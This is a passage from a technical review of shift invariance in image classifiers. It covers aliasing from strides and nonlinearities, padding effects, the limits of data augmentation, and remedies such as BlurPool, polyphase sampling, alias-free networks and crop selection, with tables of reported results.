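This blur removes the fastest wave entirely and halves the slower one. The blurred row is still not shiftable, because the slower wave takes exactly four pixels per cycle and so lies at the Nyquist limit. The samples (¼,¼) could also come from a constant row. The sum is still correct, because it depends only on *R*[0] and *R*[2], and the blur has set *R*[2] to zero. Shiftability is therefore sufficient for a stable sum but not necessary.

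In a network, a nonlinear function usually follows. If the next layer subtracts 0.3 from each value and applies a ReLU, the two sums differ again.

| Step | Original | Shifted by one pixel | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feature map | (1,0,0,0) | (0,1,0,0) | 1 and 1 |
| Keep positions 0 and 2 | (1,0) | (0,0) | 1 and 0 |
| Blur, then keep positions 0 and 2 | (½,0) | (¼,¼) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Subtract 0.3, then apply ReLU | (0.2,0) | (0,0) | 0.2 and 0 |

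Before the ReLU, the original and shifted versions have the same total, but it is in one value in the original and split between two in the shifted version. The ReLU keeps the single high value and sets the two lower ones to zero.

Azulay and Weiss give a similar example with a wider blur. After subsampling, their two signals are (0,4,4,0) and (1,6,1,0), which both sum to 8. After a ReLU with a "bias" of 5, they report sums of 0 and 6. A standard ReLU after subtracting 5 would give 1 instead of 6, but the sums would still differ. The same problem occurs with an ideal low-pass filter, which removes every wave above the limit. One version of the signal then has a single sample of 1, while the two largest samples of the shifted version are about 0.64, so a threshold between these values erases only the shifted version.

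Azulay and Weiss prove that subsampling first and then applying further layers gives the same result as applying those layers to the full map, with their filters spread out accordingly, and subsampling at the end. A ReLU in a later layer therefore acts as if it came before the subsampling, where it creates sharp corners and thus fast waves. Blurring the input enough would prevent all aliasing in a purely linear network, but in a real network the result also depends on the learned weights and biases, which limits how well blur layers can fix the problem.

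If each stride and each nonlinear function can make a network less stable under shifts, deeper layers should be less stable than early ones. Azulay and Weiss tested this on three trained networks. They trained new classifiers to recognise ImageNet categories from the outputs of layers at different depths, then moved the crop window by one pixel. With early layers, the predicted category changed less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. This fits the explanation, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of strides and nonlinear functions, because they accumulate together. It also cannot rule out an effect of the features themselves, which are much simpler in early layers.

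### Image borders

The stride-one proof also assumes that all positions are alike, but positions at the border are not. A filter three pixels wide, centred on the first pixel of a row, needs a value to the left of the image. Most networks use zero there, which is called zero padding. The blur from the example then turns (1,0,0,0) into (½,¼,0,0), which sums to ¾ because the remaining quarter falls outside the row. It turns (0,1,0,0) into (¼,½,¼,0), which sums to 1. Shifting the input by one pixel has therefore changed the pooled value, even though the stride is one.

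Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network can use this difference to detect where an object is. They placed the same patch in the top-left or bottom-right corner of an image and trained a network to tell the two cases apart. The network had a single 5×5 filter, followed by a ReLU and global max-pooling, so in theory it should have done no better than chance, but it made no errors. A filter that copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour shows how this is possible. It turns (0,1,0,0) into (1,0,0,0), but it turns (1,0,0,0) into all zeros, because the response lands outside the map.

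In a deep network, the border can affect values far from the edge, because each layer widens the area of the image that influences a value. Kayhan and van Gemert repeated the test with black margins of increasing width. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions with a margin of 128 pixels. By comparison, no point in a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels is more than 112 pixels from an edge. Networks trained specifically for this task succeeded at the widest margins. Networks with fixed weights from ordinary ImageNet training also succeeded, and at greater distances than networks with random weights.

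Kayhan and van Gemert also tested whether networks use absolute position when the task does not require it. A small network had to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, one arrangement always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. They then tested the network on images with the same layout and on images with the two heights swapped.

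| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same heights | Accuracy, swapped heights |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, usual width | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Zero padding, double width | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Without padding, the network ignored the order of the colours and sorted the images by height. With the usual zero padding, it did nearly the same. Height made no difference with circular padding, which fills in values from the opposite edge, or with the wider zero padding. Both of these give every pixel equal weight in the output.

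Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether networks trained only to classify photographs contain position information. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained one small additional layer to turn its feature maps into a brightness ramp from left to right, whatever the image showed. The rank correlation between the predicted and true ramps was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the additional layer worked directly on the pixels. On completely black images, which offer no clue to position, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.99. Like sensitivity to shifts, the correlation increased with depth, from 0.10 in VGG16's first block of layers to 0.66 in its last. Deeper blocks have more feature maps, but this doesn't fully explain the increase, because the last block did better than the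 one before it, which has the same number.

When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concludes that a network cannot encode position without padding. This seems to contradict Kayhan and van Gemert, whose network without padding relied on position the most, but the two groups measured different things. Without padding, each value in a feature map depends only on the image content within its window, so its position cannot be determined from the value alone. But a pixel at the edge of the image lies within fewer windows than a pixel in the middle, and this difference affects the output of global pooling.

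Experiments by Lee and colleagues help to show that the border effect is separate from aliasing. They trained a linear classifier to predict from ResNet-50's output whether an object was in the left or right half of the canvas. It was correct 99.2% of the time, even though ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling. Stride alone is unlikely to explain this, because its effects repeat every 32 pixels in ResNet-50 and so are much the same in both halves. Accuracy was still 99.0% for a version of the network with added blur layers, which suppressed the grid pattern. The border effect may be stronger on the white canvas than in photographs, because the zeros beyond the border create a sharp edge against white.

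Borders seem to affect the stability of predictions only moderately. When Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks with the wider padding on a subset of ImageNet, shift consistency for diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels rose from 90.2% to 91.4% for ResNet-50 and from 87.6% to 90.1% for ResNet-34. Position can also be useful, since skies tend to be at the top of photographs and sofas at the bottom. Kayhan and van Gemert say that a network should use position where it really distinguishes the categories.

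### Layers with a weight for every position

Some older networks, including AlexNet and VGG16, pass their last feature maps to fully connected layers instead of global pooling. These layers have a separate weight for each value at each position, so even a perfectly equivariant feature map produces a different result after a shift, unless training has made the weights for different positions match. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues consider these layers the primary source of sensitivity to position. On 160 ImageNet categories, shifts of up to 50 pixels lowered the accuracy of their standard VGG16 by nine percentage points on average. When they replaced the fully connected layers with global average pooling and a single final layer, the average drop was six points.

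That supports their view for large shifts, though two thirds of the loss remained. For one-pixel shifts, the evidence suggests a different cause, because ResNet50 has global average pooling but was no more stable than VGG16 in Azulay and Weiss's crop tests.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers also have the problem of stride, even though they have few or no pooling layers. A standard vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each patch by the same set of weights. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is the same as a convolution with a stride of 16. If the image moves by one pixel, every patch receives different content. The contents move intact from patch to patch only if the shift is a multiple of 16 pixels in both directions, which is true of one shift in 256.

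Even shifting an image by a whole number of patches can change a transformer's output. Transformers process the patches as an unordered set, so designers usually add a position code, a list of learned numbers that differs from patch to patch. The same content then produces a different input to the network when it moves to another patch. Relative position codes, which depend only on the distance between two patches, avoid this problem for shifts by whole patches but not for smaller ones.

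The attention step adds another source of instability. For each patch, the network computes the similarity to every other patch, converts the similarities into weights with an exponential function called softmax, and forms a weighted average. Like a ReLU, softmax is nonlinear and can create frequencies that the coarse grid of patches cannot represent. Michaeli and Soudry prove that some forms of attention without softmax are equivariant even to shifts by a fraction of a patch. These forms multiply pairs of feature maps position by position and add up the products. A shift changes the phases of both maps equally, so the changes cancel and the sum stays the same.

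Replacing the attention step does not by itself make a transformer indifferent to shifts. The XCiT transformers already use equivariant attention, because they apply the softmax to feature channels instead of positions. Under random cyclic shifts by whole pixels, the smallest version kept its label for only 83.7% of images, and a larger version for 91.4%. The instability must come from other parts, such as the strided layers that produce the patches, the position codes and the nonlinear functions between attention steps.

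In Shifman and Weiss's tests, the labels from DINOv2, a vision transformer, were more stable under one-pixel shifts than those from ResNet-50, although Michaeli and Soudry describe vision transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. DINOv2's architecture does not guarantee this stability, so it must come largely from training.

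## Why does training on shifted images not solve the problem?

A network with strides could still be stable if it learned filters that respond mainly to low frequencies, because subsampling would then preserve its feature maps. Training on random crops might encourage such filters, but Azulay and Weiss found that networks trained this way are fairly stable on images that resemble their training set and much less stable on others.

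### Full and partial invariance

Networks trained on random crops have partial invariance, not the full invariance that would hold for any pattern. An extreme case of partial invariance is a program that stores every training image in every position, with its label, and guesses on any other input. It makes no errors on training images in any position, so training on random crops would never reveal a fault in it. Neural networks generalise much better than this program, but their training also counts only errors on training images, so it doesn't reward stability on very different patterns.

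How much this matters depends on how varied the training images are. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, which is known as photographer's bias. To illustrate this bias, Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers. The position of the eyes shows where the face is, and the distance between them shows how large it is. Almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. Azulay and Weiss then applied a chi-squared test, which checks whether observed counts differ from expected ones, to all ImageNet categories. They concluded that the dataset is extremely biased in the positions and sizes of its objects.

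Random crops only partly correct this bias. The standard version cuts out between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area and resizes the crop (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021, *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*). This can make the dog larger relative to the frame, but not smaller. A network can therefore label all the training terriers correctly without being stable on small, distant ones.

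### Stability on unfamiliar images

Azulay and Weiss tested this explanation in three experiments. In the first, they reused the embedding protocol, which moves a shrunken photograph by one pixel on a black canvas, and varied the size of the photograph. At about 220 pixels, close to the input size of most of the networks, the one-pixel shift changed the top category about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate for the newer networks was about 30%.

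This fits the explanation, but shrinking a photograph also removes detail and makes one pixel a larger fraction of the picture. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, also objects that the padding was unfamiliar to the networks.

The second experiment avoids these problems because it uses ordinary crops. For each of 1,000 validation photographs, Azulay and Weiss found the ten most similar images in the ImageNet training set, using the features that ResNet50 computes just before its final layer. They counted a photograph as typical if these ten images were very similar to it. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted category of the most typical photographs, but it changed the category of nearly 30% of the least typical ones. Three different networks had similar rates, which suggests that the cause lies in their shared training set.

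However, unusual photographs are also harder to classify, and a network changes its answer easily when it gives several categories similar scores. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence also predicted how stable other networks' answers were on the same photograph, though apparently less well than typicality did. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the effect.

In their third experiment, Azulay and Weiss trained ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 with no augmentation, with images randomly shrunk and placed on a black background, or with images randomly enlarged and cropped. Each augmentation improved stability mainly within the range of changes it covered. They saw no evidence that the networks had learned a general rule about shifts. By contrast, their small network without subsampling was perfectly stable even on picture sizes that were not in its training data.

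### Evidence that networks can learn invariance

Other research is more favourable to augmentation. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared several networks on an expanded version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that augmentation mattered more for invariance to shifts than architecture did.

*Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (Biscione and Bowers, 2021) makes the most detailed case that networks can learn to be invariant. It distinguishes trained invariance from online invariance. A network with trained invariance recognises a new picture of a dog in any position where dogs appeared during training. A network with online invariance can learn a new object in one position and then recognise it everywhere, as people do.

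To test for online invariance, Biscione and Bowers trained networks to recognise objects 50 pixels wide at the left edge of a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, then tested them across the whole canvas. Without earlier training, AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than chance overall, and only DenseNet-121 did well on most datasets. Earlier training on ImageNet helped in every case. On handwritten letters, where chance is 3.8%, it raised VGG16's accuracy across the canvas from 5% to 84%. Earlier training on much simpler images could have the same effect. A VGG16 trained first on letters in all positions and then on digits in a single position recognised the digits across the canvas with 96.8% accuracy.

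They also compared the networks' internal representations directly. Let *T* be the average similarity between the representations of the same object in two positions, and *U* the average similarity between those of two different objects. Their measure of invariance is

$$I = \frac{T-U}{1-U}$$

The score equals 1 if moving an object does not change its representation, and 0 if moving it changes the representation as much as replacing it with another object. For example, with *T* = 0.9 and *U* = 0.4, the score is (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. Untrained networks almost always scored below 0.2. After training on objects in all positions, the networks averaged 0.83 on datasets they had not seen.

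Further training can weaken this learned invariance. One group of networks learned to recognise rendered 3D objects in all positions with at least 95% accuracy. After further training on the same objects in only one position, their accuracy across the canvas fell to about 80%. Biscione and Bowers attribute this to catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites the results of earlier training.

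Invariance also failed to spread between categories learned at the same time. In one experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine squares and trained a network on two letters in each. Letters appeared across the whole canvas, but the network recognised each letter only in its own square. In another experiment, some letters appeared everywhere and the rest only in the upper right quarter, and the network did not become fully invariant for the restricted letters. Biscione and Bowers conclude that every category must appear in every position during training, a condition that a photograph collection with photographer's bias does not meet.

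Biscione and Bowers's results are compatible with those of Azulay and Weiss, because the two groups measured different things. Biscione and Bowers moved isolated objects over large distances and counted how often the network was right. A network with an accuracy of 84%, or even 96.8%, can still make errors that appear or disappear when an object moves by one pixel. A representation score of 0.83 is high, but full invariance would require a score of 1.

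The disagreement with Gunasekar is sharper, because she found that networks can tolerate larger shifts than those they were trained on. She added a plain 8-pixel border to CIFAR-10 images in both training and testing, so the networks had already seen the border and the shifts didn't cut off any of the picture. One version of ResNet-18, trained without augmentation, had an accuracy of 91.5% on centred images and 88.0% at the worst position. Training with mirror images and random shifts of up to 4 pixels raised these figures to 96.0% and 95.6%, even though the test shifts went up to 8 pixels in each direction. For convolutional networks, training shifts of a single pixel were almost as effective. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, training shifts of up to 4 pixels made convolutional networks robust to shifts of up to 16.

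Azulay and Weiss changed the size of the training images as well as their position, so both findings may be correct. A network may cope with new positions at a familiar size but not with new sizes. In addition, Gunasekar measured accuracy, which can hide changes in individual predictions that cancel out. With accuracies of 95.96% and 95.63% at two positions, anywhere from 0.3% to 8.4% of the predictions could differ.

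### The argument from scale

If networks are stable on images like those in their training set, a large enough training set might make them stable on almost every image. Gunasekar suggests that in extremely large datasets, robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself". She made this remark in passing and did not test it, and her largest training set had 100,000 images.

Bouchacourt and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that training ResNet18 and a vision transformer on ImageNet made the representations of both much less sensitive to shifts than those of untrained versions. Adding the standard augmentation reduced this sensitivity only slightly more. Most of the learned invariance therefore came from the variety already in the photographs.

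Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNets of two sizes on training sets of about 1 million to 13 million images, then tested them on objects pasted at controlled positions onto photographic backgrounds. Accuracy depended less on the object's position as the training set and the network grew.

In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) tested eleven pretrained models on rendered objects from 54 categories. They trained each model further on objects in one standard position, then moved the objects. In one version of the test they trained only a new final layer, and in the other they trained the whole network. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the models lost. For the last column, half of the categories also appeared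 in varied positions during the further training, and the figure is the accuracy gap between these categories and the others.

| Model | Pretraining images | Final layer only | Whole network | Half of the categories varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 5.1 | 6.7 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 14 million | 0.5 | 3.7 | 43.9 |
| Vision transformer | 1.2 million | 6.5 | 3.3 | 48.1 |
| Vision transformer | 14 million | 7.0 | 2.8 | 47.2 |
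| CLIP | over 400 million | 5.7 | 5.3 | 49.3 |

More pretraining data clearly helped ResNet-50, but the vision transformer did not improve in both tests. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, lost about as much accuracy as the ResNet-50 with the smallest training set. Across all eleven models, changing an object's position lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, while changing its size lowered it by more than 20. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that position had the smaller effect because cropping imitates a change of position well, but not a change in an object's size against a fixed background.

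The last column shows the same failure that Biscione and Bowers found with letters, but in models with far more pretraining. The gaps are much larger than when no category varied, so varying only some categories can do more harm than varying none. A likely reason is that an object in an unusual position always belonged to one of the varied categories, so the position became a clue to the label.

These tests measure accuracy after fairly large movements. Shifman and Weiss tested realistic one-pixel shifts and found that OpenCLIP's labels were no more stable than ResNet-50's, while DINOv2's were more stable but still sometimes changed. In their image-retrieval test, a standard vision transformer returned the same picture after 71% of random one-pixel shifts, compared with more than 80% for OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Large-scale training seems to make transformers more stable, but not invariant. The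 models also differ in training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

### Too little variety, or the wrong architecture?

One way to separate these explanations is to remove photographer's bias and see whether the instability disappears. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues rendered about 500,000 images of 3D objects, choosing the camera and lighting uniformly at random so that neither gave a clue to the label. They then searched within the training range for small camera movements that made a network misclassify the image. They found one in more than 71% of cases, and the average movement was only 1.83%.

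Removing the bias was therefore not enough to make the networks stable in the worst case. But these movements change the perspective as well as the object's position, and Madan and colleagues searched for harmful ones instead of choosing them at random. Half a million images may also be too few. In a simplified test on artificial data, the number of training examples needed for robustness grew almost a hundredfold when the number of dimensions rose from 20 to 100.

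Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, asked whether networks can apply a transformation learned on one category to another. They trained networks on nine handwritten digits at eight evenly spaced angles, and on a tenth digit at every angle except upright. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing pose than on new examples of familiar ones. Training for more than 1,000 passes did not help, but spacing the angles more closely did.

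In Perin and Deny's mathematical analysis, which treats networks as infinitely wide, a network can handle poses missing from training if the categories are distinct and neighbouring poses are similar enough, or if its architecture already has the right symmetry built in. Neighbouring one-pixel shifts are very similar, so by this analysis networks could learn considerable stability on familiar categories without learning a general rule. Perin and Deny also cite theoretical work showing that training on every transformed version of every image makes the average of many networks respond consistently, even outside the training data. But random crops do not include every transformed version, and most classifiers are single networks.

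A more decisive experiment would train the same architecture, with and without strides, on increasingly varied images in which position and size are unrelated to category. Researchers would then measure how often a random one-pixel shift changes the prediction, including on unfamiliar objects, and compare images on which the networks are equally confident. If too little variety causes the instability, the strided network's rate of changed predictions should fall towards zero as variety grows. If the strides cause it, that rate should level off above the rate for the network without strides. Strides should also produce a periodic pattern, with fewer changes at shifts that are multiples of the combined stride, whereas a lack of variety gives no reason to expect one. Lee and colleagues found such a pattern in networks trained on ImageNet, so strides explain at least part of the instability there.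 None of these studies made the full comparison on a training set as large as OpenCLIP's.

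## Can changes to the network or to its input restore stability under shifts?

Training can make a strided network stable on familiar images, but it leaves the strides in place. Several research groups have therefore changed the architecture or the way an image enters the network. Their methods differ in what they guarantee. Blurring before each stride guarantees nothing. Polyphase sampling gives exact stability under cyclic shifts by whole pixels, and alias-free networks come close to exact stability under shifts by fractions of a pixel as well. Crop selection guarantees a minimum probability of stability under realistic shifts.

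### Blurring before each stride

BlurPool, which Zhang proposed in 2019, keeps max-pooling but blurs the maxima before the layer discards most of them. In the earlier pooling example, the maxima were (0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1). A stride of two keeps (0,1,0,1), or (1,1,1,1) if the row moves by one pixel. If the layer first replaces each maximum with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, it keeps (½,1,½,1) before the shift and (¾,¾,¾,¾) after it. These results still differ, but they are much closer, and both have a mean of ¾.

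The same idea works for other strided layers. A strided convolution becomes a convolution at every position, followed by the ReLU, the blur and the subsampling. Average pooling already blurs a little, so Zhang replaced it with a stronger filter. He tested three filters, with weights in each direction proportional to (1,1), (1,2,1) and (1,4,6,4,1).

On ImageNet, these filters raised ResNet-50's shift consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, with the widest filter helping most. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. The filters also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Zhang had not expected this, because blurring removes detail and network designers had largely given up average pooling after max-pooling proved more accurate.

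The blur has no weights to learn, but a convolution that used to skip three quarters of its positions now has to compute all of them. Zhang considered this too much computation for the first strided convolution in ResNet-50, which works at full image resolution, and left that layer unchanged. The modified network therefore still has one stride without a blur.

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with the widest filter. In their embedding test, a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted category about 15% of the time. With the ordinary PyTorch networks, the prediction had changed for 18 to 20% of pictures on a black canvas. If these figures are comparable, the blur prevented between a sixth and a quarter of the changes. In the crop test, the blurred networks were stable on photographs that resembled the training set, but on the least typical ones their predictions still changed up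 to 20% of the time. Azulay and Weiss attribute the remaining instability to the nonlinear functions that follow the subsampling.

Extra blur can also do harm. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* reports the effect of adding the widest filter to small networks trained on CIFAR-10. The filter greatly reduced invariance in the network without subsampling, where the blur had no aliasing to prevent.

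### Choosing the sampling grid from the content

Removing every stride makes a network exactly invariant to cyclic shifts by whole pixels, but it greatly increases the computation. ResNet-50 shrinks an image of 224 by 224 pixels to feature maps of 7 by 7. Without strides, its last layers would compute values at 50,176 positions instead of 49, about a thousand times as many. Their filter weights would also have to be spaced further apart to cover the same part of the image.

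In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić obtain the same guarantee while keeping the strides. A stride of two can keep either the even or the odd positions of a row, and ordinary layers always keep the even ones. A one-pixel shift moves the values from one set of positions to the other, so their method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), keeps the set with the larger sum of squares.

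| Step | Original row | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Full row | (1,3,0,2) | (2,1,3,0) |
| Values at positions 0 and 2 | (1,0), energy 1 | (2,3), energy 13 |
| Values at positions 1 and 3 | (3,2), energy 13 | (1,0), energy 1 |
| Kept by an ordinary stride | (1,0), sum 1 | (2,3), sum 5 |
| Kept by APS | (3,2), sum 5 | (2,3), sum 5 |

APS keeps the same two values both times. Only their order changes, and global average pooling ignores order. A later ReLU receives the same values, so it cannot make the outputs differ as it does after a blur.

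An image with a stride of *s* in each direction has *s*² possible grids. If *y*ᵢⱼ stands for the values that remain when sampling starts at row *i* and column *j*, APS selects

$$(i^*,j^*) = \arg\max_{i,j}\ \lVert y_{ij}\rVert_2$$

The norm covers all of the layer's feature maps together, so they all use the same grid. The choice could be inconsistent if two grids had exactly equal energy, but Chaman and Dokmanić argue that such a tie is very unlikely in practice.

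A network with adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), circular padding and global average pooling gives the same output for every whole-pixel cyclic shift of an image, even before training. Data augmentation does not provide this full invariance. Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, compared the two methods on normal CIFAR-10 images and on the same images flipped top to bottom. The shift consistency of a ResNet-18 trained with data augmentation fell from 97.8% on normal images to 84.9% on flipped ones, while with APS it was 100% on both. However, the APS network classified only 47.6% of the flipped images correctly, so many of its stable predictions were wrong.

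APS does not prevent aliasing, so fine detail still turns into false coarse patterns, but the patterns are the same for every shift. Chaman and Dokmanić suggest adding a slight blur to improve accuracy. APS also saves less computation than an ordinary stride, because the layer must compute all the candidate values before choosing between them.

The guarantee holds only for shifts by whole pixels. If the row (1,3,0,2) shifts by half a pixel, and each new value is the average of two old neighbours, it becomes (1½,2,1½,1). The even positions then have energy 4.5 and the odd ones 5, so APS keeps (2,1), which sums to 3. Before the shift it kept (3,2), which sums to 5. Neither grid could recover that pair, because the 3 is no longer in the row.

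### Alias-free networks

A moving camera rarely shifts a scene by a whole number of pixels. Alias-free networks handle fractional shifts by treating each feature map as samples of a continuous signal and limiting every layer to frequencies its grid can represent. Hagay Michaeli, Tomer Michaeli and Daniel Soudry built a convolutional network of this kind in 2023. Michaeli and Soudry's Alias-Free ViT extended the approach to transformers in October 2025.

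Nonlinear functions need special treatment, because they create new fast waves. An alias-free layer handles them in four steps:

1. It upsamples the feature map, which means interpolating it onto a finer grid.
2. It applies the nonlinear function there, where the grid has room for faster waves.
3. It filters out all waves that are too fast for the original grid.
4. It downsamples the result to the original size.

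Most nonlinear functions create waves of unlimited frequency, so some aliasing remains even on the finer grid. Polynomials are an exception. Squaring a wave, for instance, gives a constant and a wave of twice the frequency:

$$\cos^2 t = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2t$$

A grid twice as fine can represent both, so the filter in the third step removes everything that would have caused aliasing. The 2023 convolutional network used polynomials for this reason, and in theory it is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts of any size. In the transformer, polynomials reduced the ImageNet accuracy of the smallest model, XCiT-Nano, from 70.4% to 65.8%, so Michaeli and Soudry kept GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and accepted a small loss of consistency.

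Michaeli and Soudry also had to change how the transformer cuts an image into patches. Filtering the image before a single stride of 16 would remove nearly all fine detail. XCiT, the transformer they modified, instead reduces the resolution by the same factor with several small-stride convolutions. They put a filter before each of these strides, so the early layers can still use fine detail before a later filter removes it. They left out the position codes, which turned out not to be needed. The otherwise unmodified XCiT-Nano was slightly more accurate without them, at 70.7%.

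The attention step also has to shift along with the image. In a transformer, attention works on three tables of numbers, *Q*, *K* and *V*, with one row for each position and one column for each feature map. The standard and the linear form are

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q\,f(K^\top V)$$

where *d* is the number of columns and *f* can be any function. Every column of *Q*, *K* and *V* is a fixed mixture of the layer's feature maps, so it shifts when they shift. The standard form compares positions with positions in *QK*ᵀ, and its softmax is a source of aliasing.

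In the linear form, each entry of *K*ᵀ*V* is the dot product of two feature maps, a column of *K* and a column of *V*. For the columns (1,2,0,0) and (3,1,0,0), the entry is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. If both move by one position, to (0,1,2,0) and (0,3,1,0), it is still 5. The same holds for fractional shifts because the phases cancel, as described earlier. The entries don't depend on where the image content is, so applying any function *f* to them preserves the invariance. Multiplying *Q* by the result mixes its columns in proportions that don't change with the shift, so the output shifts along with the image. XCiT uses a closely related form with *Q* and *V* swapped.

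The table shows the results for XCiT-Small on ImageNet. The consistency columns use random cyclic shifts. For worst-case accuracy, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all 169 cyclic shifts on a grid. The whole-pixel grid extends six pixels in each direction, and the half-pixel grid extends three.

| Measure | Unmodified | With APS | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
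| Accuracy | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Consistency, whole pixels | 91.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Consistency, half pixels | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Worst-case accuracy, whole pixels | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Worst-case accuracy, half pixels | 71.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Training time | 69 hours | 98 hours | 487 hours |

Half-pixel shifts changed the prediction of the unmodified model in 10.2% of cases, compared with 6.0% for APS and 0.6% for the alias-free model. The figure of 78.2% for APS overstates its robustness. APS gives the same output for any two shifts that differ by whole pixels, so the 169 shifts on the half-pixel grid produce only four different outputs. A finer grid would probably find more errors.

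Alias-free training took seven times as long as ordinary training on the same eight graphics processors. Part of the difference may come from the batch size (the number of images processed together), which was half as large for the modified models. Alias-free training still took five times as long as training the APS model, which used the same batch size. Michaeli and Soudry attribute most of the extra time to the repeated Fourier transforms used for filtering and resizing, which current graphics processors do not seem to handle efficiently.

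The results do not show that built-in invariance helps most when training images are scarce. When Michaeli and Soudry trained XCiT-Small from scratch on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, the alias-free model reached 83.4% accuracy and the unmodified one 85.3%. The alias-free model was ahead, by 0.2 points, only when both had first been trained on ImageNet.

### What a real camera movement changes

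The proofs for polyphase sampling and alias-free networks assume that a shifted image contains the same content in a different place. A realistic shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the row (1,3,0,2) is a window on the longer row (0,1,3,0,2). Moving the window one pixel left gives (0,1,3,0), because the 2 leaves the frame and a 0 enters. APS now keeps (0,3), which sums to 3 instead of 5.

One new column is less than half a percent of a photograph 224 pixels wide, so its direct effect is small. But if two grids have almost the same energy, the new column can change which one is selected, and then every value in the output comes from a different grid. Alias-free networks never switch grids in this way, but the new pixels still change the feature maps near the border, and later layers spread the change inwards.

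Alias-free designs still help in practice. When Michaeli and Soudry moved a crop window by up to six pixels, the Alias-Free ViT had higher worst-case accuracy than the unmodified XCiT, the APS version and three other transformers. Before Shifman and Weiss added crop selection, the 2023 alias-free convolutional network had the most stable labels in their tests, but its internal representation was less stable. For about 10% of images, a one-pixel shift of the crop could change which photograph the network ranked as most similar, even though the network is invariant to cyclic shifts.

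It is unclear how much accuracy this network loses. On this test's 1,000 images it reached 74.91%, compared with 78.29% for ConvNeXt-T, the design it modifies. But Shifman and Weiss also quote 82.11% from the original publication, for the full ImageNet validation set.

### Selecting the crop

Shifman and Weiss leave the network as it is and change its input. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection (RICS), tries to give the network exactly the same pixels before and after a shift. For an image of *n* by *n* pixels, it works as follows:

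1. Consider every smaller crop of *k* by *k* pixels inside the image. There are (*n* − *k* + 1)² of them.
2. Give each crop a score that depends only on the pixels inside it.
3. Discard every crop at the edge of the range of positions, and every crop that does not score higher than its eight neighbours.
4. Pass the highest-scoring remaining crop to the classifier, and use its answer.

When the image shifts slightly, most crops stay inside the frame with the same pixels, so their scores don't change. If the best-scoring crop is among them and no better-scoring one enters the frame, the classifier receives the same input and must give the same answer.

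The score does not have to indicate where the object is. One version multiplies the crop's pixels by a fixed set of random weights, adds up the products and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which has positive weights in the middle and negative ones around it, so it responds to large blobs. Neither version requires training, and the network still runs only once per image.

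The theorem assumes that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere. If an adversary may shift the image by up to Δ pixels in each direction, the probability that some shift changes the output is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

The proof is based on counting crops. Together, the allowed shifts expose (*n* − *k* + 1 + 2Δ)² different crops, and (*n* − *k* + 1 − 2Δ)² of these stay inside the frame under every shift. If the best of all the exposed crops is in this shared central block, every shifted image contains it, so the method always selects it. The probability that the best crop is in this block is the second count divided by the first.

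Shifman and Weiss used *n* = 224 and *k* = 140. For one-pixel shifts, the ratio is (83/87)², so the output must stay the same for at least 91% of images on average. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the guarantee drops to 42%. Actual stability is higher, because a good classifier often gives the same label to two different crops.

The table shows the results with random weights. Its stability columns give the share of images that kept their label under the worst realistic shift.

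| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Stable, 1 pixel | Stable, 9 pixels |
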